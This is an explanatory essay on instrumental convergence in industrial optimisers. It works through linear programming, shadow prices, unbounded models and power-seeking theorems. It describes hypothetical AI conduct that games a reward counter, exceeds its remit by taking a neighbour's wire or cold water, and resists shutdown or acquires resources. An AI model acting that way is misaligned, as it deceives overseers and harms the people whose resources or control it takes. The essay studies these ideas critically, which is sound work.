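# Do real industrial optimisation objectives push AI controllers toward broad resource-seeking?

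## The question and the terms it needs

Optimisers help with the daily running of many factories, warehouses and power systems. An optimiser is any system that picks actions or plans to score best on a stated objective, which is a number to make as large or as small as possible, such as tonnes produced, kilowatt-hours used or euros earned. Some researchers in AI safety argue that almost any objective gives a capable enough system reason to gather money, equipment, computing power and influence beyond what its task requires. They call this claim instrumental convergence, because the idea is that very different final goals lead to the same means, and its best-known illustration is industrial.

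The illustration comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) imagines a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human brains in practically every field, whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip plants. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom put the AI in charge of a factory's production, with the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The factory setting makes the worry harder to dismiss, because "maximise output" is an ordinary request for a plant manager to make.

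Bostrom doubted that a fixed quota, such as making a million paperclips and then stopping, would solve the problem. An AI that reasons with probabilities never puts the chance of a miscount at exactly zero, so another recount always improves the expected result slightly, and so does building more equipment to recount with. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) he had made the same point about a goal of 32 paperclips, provided that the agent loses nothing relevant by going on. That condition fails in most real plants, because a recount takes staff and machine hours that the objective counts as losses. According to John Danaher's summary for the IEET, an institute for technology ethics, Bostrom also doubted looser targets, such as stopping once success is 95 per cent probable, because nothing guarantees that the AI would reach 95 per cent by a route that people would find natural. Danaher himself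 was unsure what to make of so many stacked possibilities.

### The claim in its original form

Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, stated the general claim before the factory version existed. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) lists "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, and defines them as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The drive that matters most for industry is the one toward acquiring resources and using them efficiently. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the published version of his conference talk on the paper, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, including chess, and a robot that values only chess would give no weight to who already held them. Omohundro therefore expected it to steal resources, break into other machines and resist being switched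 off. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later text of his, adds money, which the robot could spend on chess books and tutors. Omohundro based these predictions on reasoning about future systems, without having observed such a robot.

Most later writers quote Bostrom's wording of the thesis. He called a means "convergent" if having it would make success more likely for many different final goals and in many circumstances, and he inferred that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such means. He disliked the word "drive", which suggests a psychological urge. People have no drive to file tax returns, for example, but they file them because not doing so would cause trouble with nearly everything else they want.

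He also qualified the thesis in ways that are easy to miss in the paperclip story. He predicted unlimited acquisition for a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and has technology that makes new resources very easy to obtain. He wrote that investing in more resources may often not be worthwhile for agents that lack such technology or that compete with others of similar power. Every plant controller in service today falls under at least one of those exceptions.

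The philosopher David Thorstad divides the thesis further in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Bostrom's sentence claims both that some means would help with many goals and that many agents will in fact pursue those means. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. The argument for existential risk also needs a third, much stronger claim, that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad mainly criticises formal theorems about power-seeking.

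The middle claim is the most interesting one for industry. A controller that quietly took steel from a neighbouring production line would confirm a modest version of the thesis without posing an existential threat.

### One plant, described as an optimisation problem

Suppose a small plant makes paperclips and staples from steel wire, and a planning program decides each morning how many tonnes of each to make. Those two tonnages are the decision variables, the quantities the optimiser may set. The objective is the day's profit. The plant has 10 tonnes of wire and 18 machine hours a day. These limits are constraints, which a plan must satisfy even if doing so lowers the profit.

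If the objective and all the constraints are linear, so that doubling a tonnage doubles its contribution to each of them, the problem is a linear program. Say that a tonne of clips earns €300 and takes three machine hours, while a tonne of staples earns €200 and takes one. With x tonnes of clips and y tonnes of staples, the program is to maximise 300x + 200y subject to x + y ≤ 10 (wire), 3x + y ≤ 18 (machine hours), and neither tonnage below zero. The constraints define a four-sided region of possible plans, and a best plan always lies at one of its corners. Making nothing earns €0, six tonnes of clips alone earn €1,800, ten tonnes of staples alone earn €2,000, and four tonnes of clips with six of staples earn €2,400. The solver therefore outputs only two numbers, x = 4 and y = 6. That plan uses up all the wire and all the machine time. Another tonne of wire would raise the best profit by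 an amount economists call the shadow price of wire, but the program has no variable for ordering more wire or taking someone else's.

A Markov decision process describes choices that follow one another under uncertainty. It consists of:

- states, such as how worn the clip machine's dies are and how much wire remains;
- actions, such as running slowly, running fast, or stopping to change the dies;
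- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward R(s, a), a number attached to each step, here the tonnes of clips made in that hour.

"Markov" means that the chances depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state, and the objective is the expected sum of rewards. In reinforcement learning, an agent finds a good policy by learning to maximise a numerical reward through repeated experiments on the task (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *AI Finds A Way*). The reward steers the training, but whether the trained system then pursues reward in any internal sense is a separate question, and Thorstad warns against confusing the two.

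The horizon is how far into the future an optimiser counts the effects of its actions. It can be a fixed number of steps, or it can come from a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γ to the power t. With hourly steps and γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is roughly 100 hours. Suppose that changing the dies stops production for an hour and raises output by 5 per cent from then on. It takes 20 hours of running to make up the lost output, so an optimiser with a week's horizon will change the dies, but one with an eight-hour horizon never will.

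Acquiring a resource, like changing the dies, requires an outlay now for a gain later, which is why the horizon matters so much to instrumental convergence. *Superintelligence 12*, a post written for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, notes that short horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil should make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable. Discounting penalises the delay between outlay and gain, but on its own it limits acquisition less than it seems to. Bostrom points out that it shrinks the present value of both the outlay and the gain from an acquisition far in the future, so there need not be any date after which acquisition stops being worthwhile.

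### Three grades of behaviour

People use phrases like "the AI grabbed more resources" for very different events, and much of the disagreement about industrial optimisers comes from confusing these events. It helps to distinguish them by whether the optimiser stays within its remit, meaning the actions, equipment, money and data that its owner has authorised it to use for its task.

Grade 1 is heavy use of allotted resources. For example, on a night when electricity is cheap, the optimiser at the wire plant runs both air compressors at full rated load until morning and fills the storage tanks. The engineers who wrote the objective would approve this plan, though the meter reading might alarm someone in accounts.

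Grade 2 is exploiting a specification gap while staying inside the remit. A specification gap is a difference between the objective and constraints as written and what their authors wanted. Suppose that the reward counts clips as they leave the forming machine, before inspection. A policy trained on that reward might run the machine 30 per cent faster, fast enough that a third of the clips come out bent. If nearly all were sound before, the count rises by 30 per cent while saleable output falls by about 13 per cent. This is usually called specification gaming, or reward hacking when the objective is a reward. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". According to a reply in the online discussion of *Specification gaming*, gaps can occur at two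 levels. Counting clips before inspection is a fault in the design of the objective, whereas a sensor that registers vibration as passing clips is a fault in its implementation, which rewriting the objective would not fix.

Grade 3 is reaching beyond the remit, or resource-seeking. It means acquiring money, equipment, computing power, access or influence that the owner never granted, because it helps the objective. Suppose the plant shares a loading dock with another firm. The owner has authorised the optimiser to read the dock's delivery schedule, but someone carelessly set up its account so that it can edit the schedule too. If the optimiser redirects the neighbour's wire delivery to its own line, it exceeds its remit even though the software allowed the edit, because the remit covers only what the owner authorised.

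To tell the grades apart, an investigator would first compare the log of actions with the list of what the owner authorised. Any action not on the list is a candidate for grade 3. If every action is on the list, the investigator would then measure the intended result independently of the objective, in this case by weighing the clips that pass inspection. If that weight improves along with the objective score, the behaviour is heavy use. If the score improves but the weight does not, the optimiser has found a gap between the objective and the intended result.

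Candidates for grade 3 need one more test, because ordinary faults can also make a controller cross boundaries. A wrong network address, for instance, might send commands to the neighbour's compressor without helping to meet the objective. Engineers can rerun the case in simulation with the acquisition made useless, for example by ensuring that redirected wire never arrives, and check whether the behaviour disappears after retraining or replanning. They can also change the objective from output to energy saving. If the controller makes the same acquisition under both objectives, that is a small instance of convergence proper.

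Suppose the owner connects the optimiser to the purchasing system without a spending limit, and it buys five years' supply of wire. This resembles Bostrom's factory, but it is a specification gap because every purchase lies within the remit. The classification therefore depends on how broad the remit is. If a record contains no grade 3 cases, the optimisers may have stayed within narrow limits, or the limits may have been so wide that few actions could exceed them.

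### Does exploiting gaps lead to reaching further?

Gap exploitation is by far the better documented of the two. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a systematic review that found strong evidence of specification gaming across numerous systems and no clear example of full intentional power-seeking. (The review predates 2026, which is a long time ago for the newest kinds of agent.)

The first finding does not by itself support a prediction about the second behaviour, because a plant can have a bad clip counter and meet none of the conditions for reaching beyond the remit. Bending the clips took a speed setting, a badly placed counter and enough trials to find the combination. Reaching beyond the remit takes much more. Some available action has to acquire something, and the optimiser's model or training history has to connect that action with a better score. The gain also has to arrive within the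 horizon and outweigh any losses from the action.

People who expect systems that game their objectives to also act outside their remit think both behaviours have the same cause. Whoever writes an objective leaves out most of what they care about, and strong search finds actions that score well because of those omissions. When the search has more possible actions, some of the ones it finds will be outside the remit, since an objective that doesn't rule out bent clips doesn't rule out taking the neighbour's wire either. On this view, an access restriction is another written specification and also has gaps. Omohundro made the point about self-modification, where he expected a capable system to treat barriers as problems to work around. The 26 anecdotes that Dharna and colleagues collected from machine-learning researchers give the view some support. They distinguish systems that game a training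 signal from systems that break the intended constraints of their training environment, doing things that developers had thought impossible, and they report cases of both. Breaking a constraint falls well short of acquiring resources, but these cases show that the same optimisation pressure can make both rewards and boundaries fail.

*Institutional AI* explains the lack of examples of power-seeking by saying that the systems were probably not yet sophisticated enough. That may be right, but the same explanation would be available if the theory were wrong. The lack of examples should therefore count for little either way until someone tests systems that have both the ability and the opportunity to seek power.

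*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) accepts that reward hacking is real but repeats an older objection to the rest of the story, that maximising the number of paperclips can hardly be a sign of intelligence. Bostrom's definition answers this objection, because he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means, which can serve any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) concludes that none of the leading defences of the instrumental convergence thesis establishes it in a form strong enough to support the argument about existential risk. His conclusion does not rule out weaker and more local forms of resource-seeking, which are the ones a plant operator would meet.

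*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the European-funded research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, makes the objection that bears most directly on industrial controllers. It argues that an algorithm searches a space that its designers defined, and that its goal has no meaning outside that space. More computing power makes a chess program better at chess but does not enable it to consider bribing the referee. The wire planner fits this description because it chooses only two tonnages. But the post concedes that if designers extend the search space to actions beyond the chessboard, they should expect the program to find the tactics that Omohundro described. The two sides therefore disagree less than their tone suggests, and for any given plant much of the dispute depends on which actions its optimiser can represent and carry out.

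## When a planning model puts a value on having more

The planner in the paperclip plant had no variable for ordering more wire, but its solution implied that another tonne would have raised the day's maximum profit by €150. Operations research, which applies mathematical optimisation to planning, routinely produces such values, and managers use them to decide whether to rent a machine or pay overtime. These values are probably the closest thing in ordinary industrial software to the reason for acquiring resources that Omohundro and Bostrom described. A model with two products can show when such a value leads to purchases and when the purchases stop.

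### What one more hour is worth

A workshop makes brackets and hooks. A bracket earns €30 after materials and takes two machine hours and one labour hour. A hook earns €20 and takes one hour of each. The workshop has 100 machine hours and 80 labour hours a week. With x brackets and y hooks, neither below zero, the problem is to

maximise 30x + 20y
subject to 2x + y ≤ 100 (machine hours) and x + y ≤ 80 (labour hours).

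The best plan is 20 brackets and 60 hooks, which earns €1,800 and uses all the machine and labour hours. With 101 machine hours, the best plan would be 21 brackets and 59 hooks, which would earn €1,810. With one more labour hour instead, it would be 19 brackets and 62 hooks, which would also earn €1,810. Each resource therefore has a shadow price of €10 an hour.

A solver gets these prices without solving the problem again, because every linear program has a dual, a second linear program that values the resources. McCarl and Spreen (2020), in *Duality in Linear Programming*, describe the dual as the problem of someone who wants to buy up the resources as cheaply as possible. Suppose an outsider offers to buy all the workshop's hours at u euros per machine hour and v euros per labour hour. The owner will refuse unless the hours that go into a bracket fetch at least €30 and those that go into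 a hook at least €20. So the outsider minimises 100u + 80v subject to 2u + v ≥ 30 and u + v ≥ 20. The cheapest acceptable offer is €10 for each hour, or €1,800 in total, which equals the workshop's best profit. The two totals are equal for every linear program that has a best plan.

Duality also shows that a shadow price can't be negative when the constraint sets a maximum. Raising the maximum can't make the best result worse, because the old plan remains available. The shadow price is zero whenever the plan leaves some of the resource unused. Free extra resources therefore never hurt, whatever the objective, which is a small, provable version of instrumental convergence. Whether they help depends on the objective, as the same workshop shows under four different objectives.

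| Objective | Best plan | Value of one more machine hour | Value of one more labour hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most profit | 20 brackets, 60 hooks | €10 | €10 |
| Most items | 80 items, at most 20 of them brackets | nothing | 1 item |
| Most brackets | 50 brackets | half a bracket | nothing |
| Least electricity, filling an order for 20 brackets and 30 hooks | the order and nothing more | nothing | nothing |

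A plant run to save energy is like the case in the last row. Once it can fill its orders, more of the same capacity has no value, although a more efficient machine might.

*Marginal values* notes that shadow prices correctly predict the change in profit for small enough changes in a resource, but can be wrong for larger ones. In the workshop, an extra machine hour is worth €20 when there are fewer than 80 hours, €10 between 80 and 160, and nothing after that, because by then all the labour is going into brackets and nobody is left to run the machines longer. At exactly 160 hours, the value depends on the direction of the change, because losing an hour costs €10 but gaining one adds no profit.

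Firms can also misread a shadow price as the most they should pay. *The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price* points out that the profit per item usually has some costs deducted already. If the €30 and €20 profits were net of a €12 hourly wage, the €10 shadow price would come on top of that wage, and an hour of overtime would be worth up to €22. Brown and Rosenthal (2008) are harsher in *Optimization Tradecraft*. Drawing on hundreds of projects for government and industry, they call classical sensitivity analysis "bunk" and recommend changing the inputs and solving the model again, which modern solvers do quickly.

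### Giving the model something to buy

So far the solver sets only x and y, and the €10 appears in a report that a manager might not read. For the solver to buy more of the input, someone has to add a decision variable for the amount bought. Let m be the number of machine hours hired at €6 each. The objective becomes 30x + 20y − 6m, and the machine constraint becomes 2x + y ≤ 100 + m.

The best plan now hires 60 hours, makes 80 brackets and no hooks, and earns €2,040. Each hired hour lets one worker make a bracket instead of a hook, which adds €10, and the hour costs €6. After 60 hours there are no hooks left to replace, so hiring stops, even though the model sets no limit on it. The fixed supply of labour is now the limit, and its shadow price rises from €10 to €18. *Economical interpretation of the dual solution* works through a similar decision, in which an hour on a fully used machine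 returns $8 and rents for $6, while an hour on an idle machine isn't worth renting.

Suppose the workshop can also hire labour, at €8 an hour. A bracket made entirely with hired hours costs 2 × €6 + €8 = €20 and sells for €30. No input is fixed any longer, and neither the prices nor the hours per bracket change with volume, so every extra bracket adds €10 of profit. The model is now unbounded, which means that its objective can be improved without limit and it has no best plan. The dual has no solution either. An outsider need not pay more than €6 and €8 for hours that anyone can hire at those rates, which comes to at most €20 for the hours in a bracket, but the owner will not accept less than €30. McCarl and Spreen state the general rule that when a problem is unbounded, its dual has no solution.

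If customers will buy at most 200 brackets and 100 hooks a week and the model includes those limits, the best plan makes exactly that many, hires 400 machine hours and 220 labour hours, and earns €3,840. Demand, rather than hours, now limits profit, and the shadow prices of the sales limits are €10 per bracket and €6 per hook. Adding an advertising variable that brought in any number of bracket buyers at €4 each would make the model unbounded again.

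Operations research supports this part of the resource-seeking argument best. When a modeller makes one scarce input purchasable, something else becomes scarce, and the plan keeps growing until it reaches a limit that no purchase can raise. Such purchases are ordinary. In AMPL's *Refinery production and shadow pricing*, a teaching model from a maker of optimisation software, the refinery chooses how much of each crude oil to use and pays for it. The model also caps each crude at the amount available and each product at the refinery's capacity.

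### What the solver returns

Given the unbounded workshop, a solver stops and reports a status rather than ordering an astronomical number of machine hours. Some solvers can also supply a ray. According to *UnbdRay*, in the manual for the widely used commercial solver Gurobi, a ray is a list of changes that turns any feasible solution into another feasible solution with a better objective. For the workshop, the ray could be one more bracket, two more hired machine hours and one more hired labour hour, with each repetition adding €10.

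A ray gives a direction but no distance. AIMMS's *Unbounded Ray*, documentation for a modelling package that can use Gurobi, explains that the software receives the ray in place of the variables' normal values. A badly written interface that treated this ray as a plan would hire only two machine hours and one hour of labour. Often there is no ray. Solvers simplify a problem before solving it, and this step sometimes establishes only that the model is either unbounded or infeasible (no plan satisfies all the constraints). Gurobi tells users to switch off some of the simplifications and run the model again to find out which it is.

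### Tracing the fault

When a model is unbounded, practitioners look for a mistake in it. FICO's *Unboundedness*, a page from another solver's manual, lists the usual causes: minimising something that should be maximised, a missing constraint, or a wrong sign. In the workshop model, a sign error would turn −6m into +6m, so hiring a machine hour would earn €6 and also loosen the machine constraint. McCarl and Spreen (1997), in *Fixing Improperly Working Models*, show that an activity that earns revenue and relaxes every constraint it appears in makes a model unbounded, however large or small the numbers are. Software can check for that pattern before the solver runs.

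Constant prices cause problems that are harder to notice, because each price may be accurate for the quantities the firm normally trades. They also make trading loops possible. If the workshop could hire machine hours at €6 and hire them out again at €7, every hour traded would add €1 to the profit, and the model would be unbounded even if the workshop made nothing. *Dealing with Models that are Unbounded* (2020), a newsletter by the agricultural economist Bruce McCarl for the modelling-software company GAMS, gives a three-variable example. One variable costs 1 per unit, another earns 3, and a constraint keeps the two equal. A third earns 1 per unit and can't exceed 20. The solver flagged the variable that costs money, although the error could equally have been on the selling side.

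To find all the variables involved, McCarl puts an unrealistically high limit, here 10 billion, on every variable that earns revenue and solves the model again. The model now has a solution, and the trouble lies with the two linked variables, which come out at 10 billion each. The third variable stays at 20.

The same method produced a result that does look like a resource grab. *A Note on Fixing Misbehaving Mathematical Programs* (McCarl, 1998) uses a model of two farms that grow crops, feed cattle and can rent land. McCarl deliberately broke the model by removing the limits on rented land and entering one farm's cattle price in cents instead of dollars. With artificial limits of one million on cattle feeding and crop sales, the solution fed a million cattle on that farm and rented about 900,000 units of land for it, while the other farm fed 50 cattle and rented no land. McCarl found that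 in real models with thousands of variables and constraints, perhaps five or six of them may be responsible for the faulty result.

Detailed accounts of unbounded models in day-to-day industrial use are rare. The farm is a constructed example, and most of the other published cases come from textbooks and manuals. A likely reason is that, as Brown and Rosenthal remark, few analysts will admit their failures and false starts, and presentations of prize-winning projects rarely discuss them. They report being called in on an "astonishing number" of models that were already built and behaving badly, but don't say how many were unbounded. The help pages of working tools give some indication that the problem occurs in practice. The World Bank's *Debugging*, for users of the bank's electricity planning model, warns that a cost accidentally set to zero allows "infinite dispatch", meaning unlimited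 use of a power source that appears to be free.

### Errors that still give a plan

McCarl counts unbounded models among the easy cases because the solver flags them. Models that return an optimal but nonsensical plan are harder to catch. In another version of the farm model, McCarl kept the limits on rented land but entered one farm's corn yield in pounds instead of bushels. The solver reported success. Its plan rented all 700 units of land allowed on that farm, planted every available unit there with corn, and implied that another unit of rented land would be worth about $16,000, compared with less than $100 for land on the other farm. Someone who knew farming would notice the mistake, but it would go uncaught if a program passed the plan straight to a leasing office.

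George Dantzig, who developed the standard method for solving linear programs, had a similar experience when he used a computer to plan his own diet in the early 1950s. *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, quotes his account. He wanted a diet under 1,500 calories that would make him feel as full as possible, and he measured fullness by the weight of the food minus its water. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar, because his data listed vinegar as containing no water. He removed vinegar from the list of foods. The next day's menu included 200 bouillon cubes, so he set a limit of three. The following menu included two pounds of bran, and when he limited the bran, the computer replaced it with two pounds of molasses. His wife Anne then took over the menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

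All of these plans were finite, so no solver would have flagged them. Energy models can produce similarly odd plans, such as charging and discharging a battery at the same time to waste surplus power.

### Limits, falling demand and rising costs

Dantzig believed that upper bounds on variables in linear programming began with his bouillon cubes. Such bounds remain the standard repair. The *Troubleshooting* guide for flixopt, a package that optimises energy systems, tells users with an unbounded model to put upper limits on all flows and a maximum size on every investment. Brown and Rosenthal recommend bounding every decision from the start, and they suggest finding the bounds with a rough test, which is to ask how many cars could be built in the model with all the steel the world produced this year. If the answer is 2.1, or 10 trillion, there is an error in the data or in how the model describes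 the use of steel.

A limit chosen only to make the error message disappear is a poor repair. If the unbounded workshop may hire at most a million hours of each kind, the plan will run up against that cap, and the amount the firm buys will depend on an arbitrary round number. The bran and molasses example shows that when a limit stops one variable but leaves the faulty objective in place, the solver turns to the next best substitute. A limit also has to cover the right period. If the planner reruns every morning with a cap of 60 hired hours and no record of earlier orders, it can hire another 60 hours each morning.

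Limits on demand work better when they describe something real, as the limits of 200 brackets and 100 hooks did. Supply limits are harder to write when several firms share a supplier, because buyers who expect rationing tend to inflate their orders.

The most realistic repair is often to let costs rise or prices fall as volume grows. Suppose that in the unbounded workshop, still without sales limits, hired machine time starts at €6 an hour and rises by one cent with each hour hired. The best plan is to hire 600 machine hours and make 700 hooks, for a profit of €3,640. It stops there because the last machine hour costs €12, so a hook made with it and an €8 hour of labour only breaks even. The plan no longer includes brackets, since each needs two of the increasingly expensive machine hours. A linear solver can approximate the rising price with a series of blocks, each with its own price and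 size limit, and will use up the cheapest blocks first.

A soft limit is also mathematically equivalent to a purchase. Brown and Rosenthal prefer to penalise breaking a constraint rather than forbid it, because managers can often negotiate their way around a restriction. If the workshop may exceed its 100 machine hours at a penalty of €6 an hour, the model is identical to the one that hires hours at €6, and the solver will exceed the limit by 60 hours. The penalty caps the constraint's shadow price, so whoever sets the penalty is deciding what the constraint is worth.

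### Plans that run stocks down

A planning model usually covers a fixed number of days or years, and anything left over at the end has no value unless the modeller assigns it one. This distortion, called the end-of-horizon effect, discourages accumulation. If the workshop plans four weeks ahead, a bracket still in the storeroom at the end of week four adds nothing to the objective, so the plan will sell it for €1 if that is the best price on offer.

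Investment suffers in the same way. McCarl and Spreen (1997), in *Multi-Year Dynamics and Linear Programming*, imagine a firm whose trucks last six years and whose model covers seven. Buying a truck in year six adds little value in the model, because nearly all of the truck's useful life falls outside the plan. They also solve a five-year plan for a farm that grows wheat and strawberries. Strawberry plants bear nothing in their first year, and the model credits the farm with $160 for each acre of newly planted strawberries at the end of the plan. Even so, the solution includes no strawberry planting in the last couple of years. Planting in the final year would be worthwhile only if the credit were at least $490 an acre.

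*On long-duration storage, weather uncertainty and limited foresight* (2025) notes that a planner with a finite number of stages has no incentive to keep energy beyond the last one and would empty the store "greedily". Its model therefore applies a very high penalty if the store doesn't finish at its starting level, which the paper acknowledges is only a coarse stand-in for the real value of stored energy. *Multi-Day Stochastic Dispatch for Power Systems With Long-Duration Storage* (2026) values the energy left at the end, separately for each zone and storage technology, and subtracts that value from the expected operating costs that the model minimises. *Ending Inventory Valuation in Multiperiod Production Scheduling* does much the same for factory stock, because finishing every plan with an empty warehouse can lead to stock-outs or too many production set-ups later.

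Setting the value too high reverses the problem. Suppose a bracket made with hired hours costs €20. If every leftover bracket is valued at €25 and storage is unlimited, the workshop model is unbounded again, because making another bracket to store always adds to the total. McCarl and Spreen mention that this can be avoided by valuing the final stock on a schedule in which the price depends on the quantity.

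Another approach is to plan further ahead than necessary, carry out only the first part, and then plan again. In *How long is long enough?* (2024), Prat, Lusby and colleagues give an exact test of whether a planning period is long enough for a battery or other store that trades at forecast prices. They solve the problem twice, once with the store forced to end as empty as possible and once as full as possible. If the two solutions can leave the same amount of energy in the store at the end of the part that will be carried out, say the first 24 hours, then nothing beyond the planning period can change what the operator should do now. Otherwise, the period is too short. They note that most studies simply pick a length. For some price patterns, no planning period is long enough.

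When an industrial optimiser with a short horizon holds on to stock, it is often because an engineer assigned a value to keeping it. This is, at most, heavy use of the resources allotted to the optimiser.

### From an unbounded model to a system that acquires things

Like Bostrom's paperclip factory, the unbounded workshop has an objective with no natural stopping point and a way to turn money into more production. But the solver returns only an error status, or at best a direction in which profit grows without limit, and no one can place an order from that. Someone then repairs the model, usually by adding a limit that existed all along, such as how many machines hire firms have or how many brackets customers can use. The infinite profit appeared only because the model omitted such limits, and a system that understood its surroundings well enough to be dangerous would know that the profit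 wasn't there.

The workshop's solver also cannot change its own limits. The 80 labour hours are a number in a data file, and hiring became possible only when a person added a variable for it, supplied a price and, presumably, connected the result to someone who could sign a contract. Without that variable, the plan would have been the same even if the shadow price had been €10,000. This supports the Responsible Intelligent Systems project's objection that an algorithm searches only the space its designers defined. It also supports the project's concession, because adding one variable was enough for the solver to buy labour it had previously only valued.

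The farm with the wrong corn yield is a better reason to worry. The solver returned a finite plan and marked it as optimal. If an automated system had carried out that plan, the firm would have rented 700 units of land because of a mix-up between pounds and bushels. This would have been an expensive error even though the model was allowed to rent that land, and a less obvious error of this kind could go unnoticed for years.

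The fact that people repair faulty models is reassuring only as long as people keep doing it. *ORPilot* (2026) describes a tool in which a large language model writes optimisation models for users. If the solver reports that a model is infeasible or unbounded, the tool has the language model revise it and try again. The paper acknowledges that this is counterproductive when the user's requirements contradict one another, since no revision can then produce a valid plan. With an unbounded model, the greater danger is that the language model adds an arbitrary cap. That would clear the error but leave a plan that buys right up to the cap, and the user might never learn that the first version had no limit. A tool that writes the whole model also chooses which inputs the solver may buy, a decision that a person made in the workshop.

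## What the power-seeking theorems imply for a controller with a fixed task

Whether the workshop's solver hired more hours depended on its objective, its prices and the variables someone had given it. Several researchers have tried to prove more generally that most objectives reward an optimiser for gaining or keeping power. Most of their theorems concern Markov decision processes, which also underlie reinforcement learning for controllers, so an engineer can check whether a plant meets their assumptions.

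### Regions that the objective ignores

Benson-Tilsen and Soares wrote *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* to give Omohundro's informal argument a mathematical form. Their model divides the universe into finitely many regions. At each step the agent picks an action for every region and decides how much of its resources to spend in each. Unspent resources carry over, and spent ones may produce more. The agent maximises the undiscounted sum of all regions' utilities over all steps up to a fixed end.

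As Thorstad restates them in his 2024 paper, the theorems concern "cheap lunches", which are ways of acting in a region that always return at least the resources put in and sometimes more. An agent that is indifferent to a region loses nothing by taking a cheap lunch there. If the extra resources would raise its utility elsewhere, every optimal strategy draws new resources from that region, either through the cheap lunch or through something better. If the agent does care about the region, but the region's best and worst states differ in utility by at most c, the same conclusion holds when the gain elsewhere exceeds c.

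Suppose a factory's cooling plant shares a pipe with the offices next door, which keep a tank of cold water. Opening a valve to use that water takes 2 kWh of pumping and replaces 50 kWh of chiller electricity, saving €9.60 at 20 cents per kWh. The best plan opens the valve if the objective counts only the factory's electricity, and still does if the objective also charges up to €6 for letting the offices get warm. Nobody gave the factory permission to use the water, so the controller would be exceeding its remit. But the theorems assume that the valve exists and that the optimiser can operate it, so they imply nothing about the offices if there is no valve.

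Thorstad finds the results plausible and unsurprising, because people also use up things they care little about, as he does when he grinds coffee beans every morning. He also points out that the weight on each region is set outside the model, so if a designer weights a region heavily, resources will flow into it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares partly answer this in their worked example, where each region holds bits that the agent can either set to a valued state or burn for energy. Even an agent that puts a high weight on a region burns some of its bits to improve the others. Similarly, a controller rewarded for comfort in the offices next door would start adjusting their temperature, even if the neighbours only wanted to be left alone.

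### Counting end states

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) instead fixed an environment and asked which actions would be optimal for most reward functions.

In a small example, an optimiser chooses between two actions. One leads to a single end state, where the optimiser stays for good. The other leads to a junction, from which it can go to any of three other end states and stay there. Each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. If only long-run reward counts, the best action is the one that leads to the end state with the highest reward. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going to the junction is best with probability 3/4.

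Turner and colleagues take any reward function, rather than one drawn at random, and consider all the ways of reassigning its values to the states. If the end states have rewards of 10, 7, 4 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them, and in 18 of these the 10 lies beyond the junction. They say an action "tends" to be optimal if, whatever the starting reward function, it beats the alternative in at least as many rearrangements as it loses. In a small example of their own, they proved that at least half of the rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised this to at least three-quarters in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They suggest that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million favours dying immediately.

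The theory defines power as the average ability to achieve different goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V\* is the best achievable discounted sum of rewards starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E averages over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the current state, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the single end state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

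Two main theorems cover which actions tend to be optimal. The first holds at every discount factor γ, but it requires one action's possible futures to contain a relabelled copy of the other action's, matching step for step. The second compares only the states or cycles where the agent can settle, and it assumes the agent maximises average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to γ = 1. The junction case meets only the second theorem's conditions, because going through the junction takes an extra step. With uniform rewards, the probability that the junction is the better choice is 1/2 + γ/4, which rises from 1/2 at γ = 0, when only the next state counts, to 3/4 as γ approaches 1.

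Seeking power can also waste time. In one of the paper's examples, the action that leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3) is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because a more direct route suits the rest. The paper's results cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, whereas many real tasks are only partly observable and trained policies are rarely optimal. The step that would matter most to a plant's neighbours, from keeping options open to accumulating resources at other agents' expense, is a conjecture in the paper for γ close to 1.

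### One meter, one objective

A plant's owner knows which objective the optimiser has, and counting rearranged objectives does not show what that objective rewards. Suppose the single end state is "everything off" and the three beyond the junction are different ways of running the plant. An optimiser told to use as little electricity as possible, with no duty to supply cooling, will choose "off". In 18 of the 24 rearrangements it would run the plant instead, but those rearrangements score a running plant above one that is off, so no energy manager would use them to minimise electricity use.

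In his 2026 paper, Thorstad calls permutations of an agent's values "motivationally inert" because the agent maximises its actual values, not the permuted ones. He suggests that the most natural defence of their relevance is that a slightly different design or training process could easily have produced one of the permuted versions. He doubts this and gives the example of his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Adding more crimes to his options increases the number of permutations that favour crime, but does little to make him more likely to commit one.

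Mistakes in industrial objectives don't resemble random permutations either. The errors in the planning models were wrong signs, wrong units and missing terms. Listing such errors for a particular controller and testing each one gives an engineer a better idea of how it might fail than counting all conceivable objectives does. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

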